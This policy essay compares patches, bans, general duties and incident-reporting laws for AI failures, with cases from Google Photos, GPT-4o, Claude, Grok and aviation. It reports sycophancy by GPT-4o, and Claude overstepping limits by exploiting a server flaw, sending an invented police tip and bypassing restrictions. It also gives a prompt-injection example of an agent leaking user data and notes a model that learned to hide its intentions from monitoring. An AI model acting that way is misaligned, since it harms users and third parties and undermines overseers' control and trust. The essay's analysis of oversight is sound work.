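In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend as gorillas. Google apologised, removed the label and promised to get better at recognising darker-skinned faces. When *Wired* tested the app in 2018, searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, even in collections that contained clear photographs of them. *The New York Times* found the block still in place in 2023. Google told the newspaper that the benefit of such labels did not outweigh the risk of harm.

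A patch makes sense here because few people need an app to find their gorilla pictures, and repeating the insult even once would be serious. The block prevents that error however badly the underlying software performs, so the absence of new complaints about gorillas doesn't show that the software got better at recognising people. The app could still attach some other offensive label to them.

OpenAI's failure was harder to spot because many users liked it. On April 25, 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later OpenAI edited the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, which quickly reduced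 the problem. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and it had no launch test for sycophancy. People in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. In the terms of the model, *s* was close to zero during the trial, because those users rewarded the fault instead of reporting it.

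The cause also violates the model's assumption that each fault is separate. OpenAI had combined several changes that looked beneficial individually, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change alone could not have revealed their combined effect.

Going back to the earlier version removed every fault the update had introduced, including any nobody had noticed, but brought back the older version's own faults. The new sycophancy tests apply to every later model but deal with one failure mode. OpenAI also made a much broader promise to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a troubling personality block a launch. This covers warnings that testers cannot yet measure, because, the company said, its evaluations "won't catch everything". The promise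 depends on managers being willing to delay a popular product because of an expert's unease, and in April OpenAI's managers launched despite such a warning.

Anthropic halted an activity before it had caused much harm. On October 9, 2026, it reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts these actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form (Claude sent an invented tip to a police department), getting around a restriction on data, and using link-shortening services to get past a web tool's limits.

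Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It did so even though it judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed that summer.

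While it lasts, the halt protects outside websites from every failure mode in those evaluations, including ones nobody has imagined. It doesn't change how Claude behaves or cover the company's other internal uses of the model. Its drawback is that some evaluations need the real internet to measure how well Claude performs real tasks.

Anthropic had already made a broader repair in April 2026, when it stopped changes to its training environments, the tasks on which its models practise, for about a month to review them. Anthropic says it flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and returned those to use only after they were fixed. This review could find flaws before they caused an incident, but it missed some, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

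Once Anthropic restores internet access to its evaluations, their safety will depend heavily on the new monitoring. Rijo reports that the monitoring blocked every case in Anthropic's report, but the company already knew about those failures, and it had warned in August that future incidents might involve different behaviour and causes. A harder test would be to develop the monitor using only three of the four categories and see whether it catches the fourth.

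## Which rules also cover failures that nobody has seen yet?

Rules written for one specific harm rarely cover new ones. Broader duties can, but they often take effect only after someone has been hurt. The table compares four kinds of rule.

| Kind of rule | Example | What happens when a new failure arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or disclosure duty for one technology or harm | EU ban on "nudification" apps | The rule applies only if the failure fits its definition | Legislators have to act again for the next harm |
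| General duty of care | EU duty on large online platforms to assess and reduce risks | The rule applies at once | Companies may not know beforehand how much care is enough |
| Performance test or safety case | California's safety case for driverless cars | The rule helps if the test or analysis reveals the failure | Testers mostly look for what they expect |
| Duty to report and investigate | Aviation | The first case still happens, but others can learn from it | Someone has to notice, report and act |

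Many laws combine several of these. Rule 11 is a general duty, so Judge Castel could use it against fake citations without a rule about AI.

### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic fake nude. They first became popular in 2017, according to Euronews (2026), but the EU's main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, did not ban them until after a scandal over Grok. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users' requests publicly on the social network X.

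In late December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted sexualised images of men and children and estimated a total of about three million. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on 101 such images in a sample of 20,000.

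X responded with patches. It limited image creation to paying users on January 8, and a week later it said Grok's public account would no longer show real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to put people in bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website kept producing sexual images in private.

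On November 19, 2025, before the scandal, the European Commission proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments added a ban on nudification tools to the bill. They reached a deal on May 7, 2026, signed the law on July 8 and applied the ban from December 2. The law took about six months from the flood of images to signature, while most of the general rules timed earlier in this report took a year or more. Legislators could move quickly because a suitable bill was already under way, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

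The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits companies from offering an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if the material is a foreseeable, reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

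The ban covers video and audio as well as images, and companies must correct misuse that users report, including new ways around their safeguards. A new prompt that produces the same kind of picture would not require a new law.

The ban is much narrower in the harms it covers. The law's introductory text excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual acts. While the law was still in draft, Seck and Maier (2026) pointed out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that it would therefore miss many of the bikini images from the Grok scandal that led to it. The ban also does not cover the Nazi and Islamic State material that researchers found among Grok's images that same week. AI Forensics (2026), in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors*, blames that material on the same weak safeguards.

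Legislators had reasons to keep the ban narrow. It restricts what people can create, and a vaguer ban might have covered medical images or apps for trying on clothes. But the same law postponed the AI Act's broader requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The requirements for AI in regulated products will start in August 2028. Both sets include risk management, which is not limited to one harm. The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The requirements would probably not have covered Grok's image editing, so the delay and the ban mostly affect different people.

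Disclosure duties can also be narrow in the kind of harm they prevent. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A label can stop a fake video from deceiving voters, whatever the video is about. But it does little for a woman shown in a fake nude, who may be humiliated even if every viewer knows the picture is fake.

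### General duties and safety tests

The EU already had a general rule that applied to Grok. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks they create, and to do so before they introduce features that could greatly change those risks. On January 26, less than four weeks after Musk's post, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had done this. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists gender-based violence and harm to mental well-being among the risks, so the investigation can cover bikini images that the later ban leaves out.

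However, the duty had not prevented the scandal. Seck and Maier think X probably did not carry out a good-faith assessment before releasing the feature. They also note that the Act covers platforms and search engines but not stand-alone nudification apps, which the new ban does cover. The effect of a general duty depends heavily on how quickly and firmly a regulator enforces it. A company that wants to comply may also find "reduce the risk" harder to follow than "do not offer this product".

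A performance test can stop a product before anyone is hurt. A test that measures an outcome, such as injuries per million miles, counts harm from every cause, including causes nobody predicted. But a product can pass a test made up of a fixed list of scenarios and still be dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* makes this point about AI developers' pre-release tests, which check for expected failures under controlled conditions. For example, the version of ChatGPT that flattered users did well on OpenAI's standard tests.

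A regulator can reject a safety case that omits an obvious hazard, without waiting for an accident. But the safety case will omit any hazard that neither the company nor the regulator has thought of.

### How aviation learns from near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed for warning other airlines.

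The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then helped create the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since 1976 pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have used it to report errors and near misses. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit them to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA's staff remove identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

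People who report also get some protection. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and sends a report within ten days, the FAA will normally not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots with another recent violation. The FAA gives up some penalties but gets information it would otherwise rarely get.

When an accident happens, the NTSB investigates. It has no aviation rules of its own to defend, and US law keeps its conclusions about the cause out of lawsuits for damages. The transport secretary has to answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days, and the NTSB publicly tracks each recommendation until it closes it. A regulator can still reject a recommendation, as NHTSA in effect did when it left safety plans for automated vehicles voluntary after the Tempe crash.

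A near-miss reporting system can pick up unfamiliar failures because people describe what happened in their own words and don't have to fit it into a category first. Near misses also provide the repeated observations needed for a Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next report describes a new kind of failure. They don't give a reliable failure rate, though, because reporting is voluntary and many people never report.

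Even in aviation, people sometimes miss the warning. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after faulty sensor data caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The night before, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely, but their written report left out important details. Regulators let the model keep flying after the crash, and five months later a second one crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people.

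### What AI incident reporting lacks

Sean McGregor's 2021 paper *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* introduced the AI Incident Database, which developers can search for similar products before releasing a new one. But the database is filled with reports by journalists, who seldom hear about a harm that almost happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

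AI also has no equivalent of the NTSB, which has the power to obtain records and the independence to publish what it finds. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out which records developers should keep so that investigators can examine incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser.

One framework divides the causes of AI agent failures into system factors, such as the agent's training; contextual factors, such as the task and the websites it visits; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, weak filtering of outside text is a system factor, and the agent's decision to treat the text as a command is a cognitive error. Blocking the page would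 stop only attacks from that page, while better filtering could also stop similar attacks from pages nobody has seen.

To test such explanations, an investigator needs records of three kinds:

- activity logs, including the user's instructions, the agent's actions and its written reasoning
- documentation of the system, and access to it
- information about the tools the agent used, such as their permissions and faults

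These records are useful because, like an aircraft's flight recorder, they start before anyone knows what will go wrong. But they can mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model penalised for reasoning about cheating learned to hide its intentions instead. Detailed logs also contain private information about users.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* leaves many other questions unanswered. Researchers do not agree on whether a near miss is an incident, or whether the same error in a thousand deployments counts once or a thousand times. Warning signs may also be spread across the developer, the company that built the app and the cloud provider, so none of them sees the whole problem. Automated monitoring does not catch every incident either. In one study of generative AI cloud services that the review cites, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

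New failures are particularly hard to categorize. If researchers had chosen categories based on technology before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most incidents would now fall under "other". Changing the categories every year would solve that problem but make it hard to compare years. The review also lists forecasting new kinds of failure as an open problem.

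### What the reporting laws require

Three laws now require some AI developers to report serious incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York deadline and starting date.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
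| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Article 73 of the EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | August 2, 2026 on paper; in practice probably December 2027 or August 2028 |

The European date is uncertain because the 2026 law changed the start date of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but left Article 73's date the same. Article 73 will cover few systems until those rules apply. A separate duty to report serious incidents has covered the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

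California counts four kinds of event as a "critical safety incident", and New York has adopted its definition:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

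A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Near misses therefore count only in the fourth case, and even then not if the model was deceptive in a test designed to provoke deception. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under this definition unless someone was hurt. Claude's invented tip to a police department probably would not count either, since it injured nobody. The EU definition excludes all near misses. It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law. California's vehicle rules are broader in one respect, because they also require reports of stalled cars even when nobody is hurt.

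The two state laws would also have missed most of the famous failures. No one died because of the invented cases in *Mata*, and Tessa was not a frontier model. Unlike most rules that followed AI failures, these laws focus on disasters that have not happened yet, but they mostly require a report only after one occurs.

If developers had to report every near miss, officials could receive more reports than they can read, and developers might stop looking for problems that they would have to disclose. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a dispute over this, in which some researchers favour compulsory reports of all incidents and near misses. One possible compromise is aviation's system, which requires reports of serious accidents and lets people report lesser events in confidence. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they warn about catastrophic risks, but it offers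 developers no leniency for admitting a mistake.

Reports also have to reach people who can use them. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require the office to establish what caused the incidents, or to issue recommendations and track them. A rival developer may learn from the summary that a model evaded its monitoring, but may not learn enough to check its own model for the same weakness.

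### Should legislators act during a crisis?

Legal scholars have argued over a similar question in finance. After the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Yale law professor Roberta Romano argued that Congress had hurriedly adopted proposals that their supporters had promoted for years, without checking whether they worked. For example, the Act stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audited, although most existing studies had found that such sales did not make audits worse. Laws like this are hard to repeal once they pass.

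John Coffee of Columbia University replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), named after the law Congress passed following the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that firms usually defeat reform because they are few, well organised and have a lot to lose, while millions of investors each have only a little to gain. A crisis briefly gives reformers the advantage. Coffee thought that if legislators didn't act then, they usually never would, and that industry would weaken the rules anyway once the public lost interest.

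Later evidence has not settled whether Sarbanes-Oxley was worth its cost. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). Financial reporting seemed to have improved and compliance costs had fallen, but the research could not show how much of the improvement the Act had caused.

The nudification ban gives each side some support. The apps had been popular for years before a scandal made a ban possible, as Coffee would expect. The gap between the ban and the bikini images fits Romano's concern about haste. But the final text improved on the drafts in at least one way. Seck and Maier had complained that the drafts did not explain which safeguards would be enough, and the law's introduction now gives examples such as content filters and training a model to refuse requests.

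SB 53 is a counterexample to the strongest version of Coffee's claim. California passed it in September 2025 without a catastrophe, a year after Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill and asked experts for advice. Coffee could fairly answer that the calmer process produced a weaker law.

Romano's *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) proposed that crisis laws expire after some years unless Congress renews them. Coffee objected that this gives industry a second chance to defeat a law when few people are paying attention. Congress tried expiry dates in the USA PATRIOT Act, which it passed 45 days after September 11, 2001. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to lapse at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The deadline had more effect in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden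 revealed the programme to the public. Congress had to decide whether to renew the provision, and it ended the bulk collection.

A review date is milder, because the law stays in force if nobody acts. The AI Act already requires the Commission to review the Act's list of banned practices every year. The Commission's 2026 review identified the lack of a ban on AI-made intimate images as a possible gap, but by then negotiators had agreed to close it. Finding the gap before Grok did the damage would have been more useful, and nudification apps had been around long enough for the Commission to do that.

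An expiry date suits stopgap rules whose details will soon be out of date, such as the SEC's first circuit breaker. A standing order that names particular AI tools could also lapse, and Rule 11 would still be in force. An expiry date would make less sense for the ban on fake nudes, because the harm will not go away when the technology changes. A review of that kind of rule could instead examine near misses and complaints that fall just outside the definition, starting with the bikini images.
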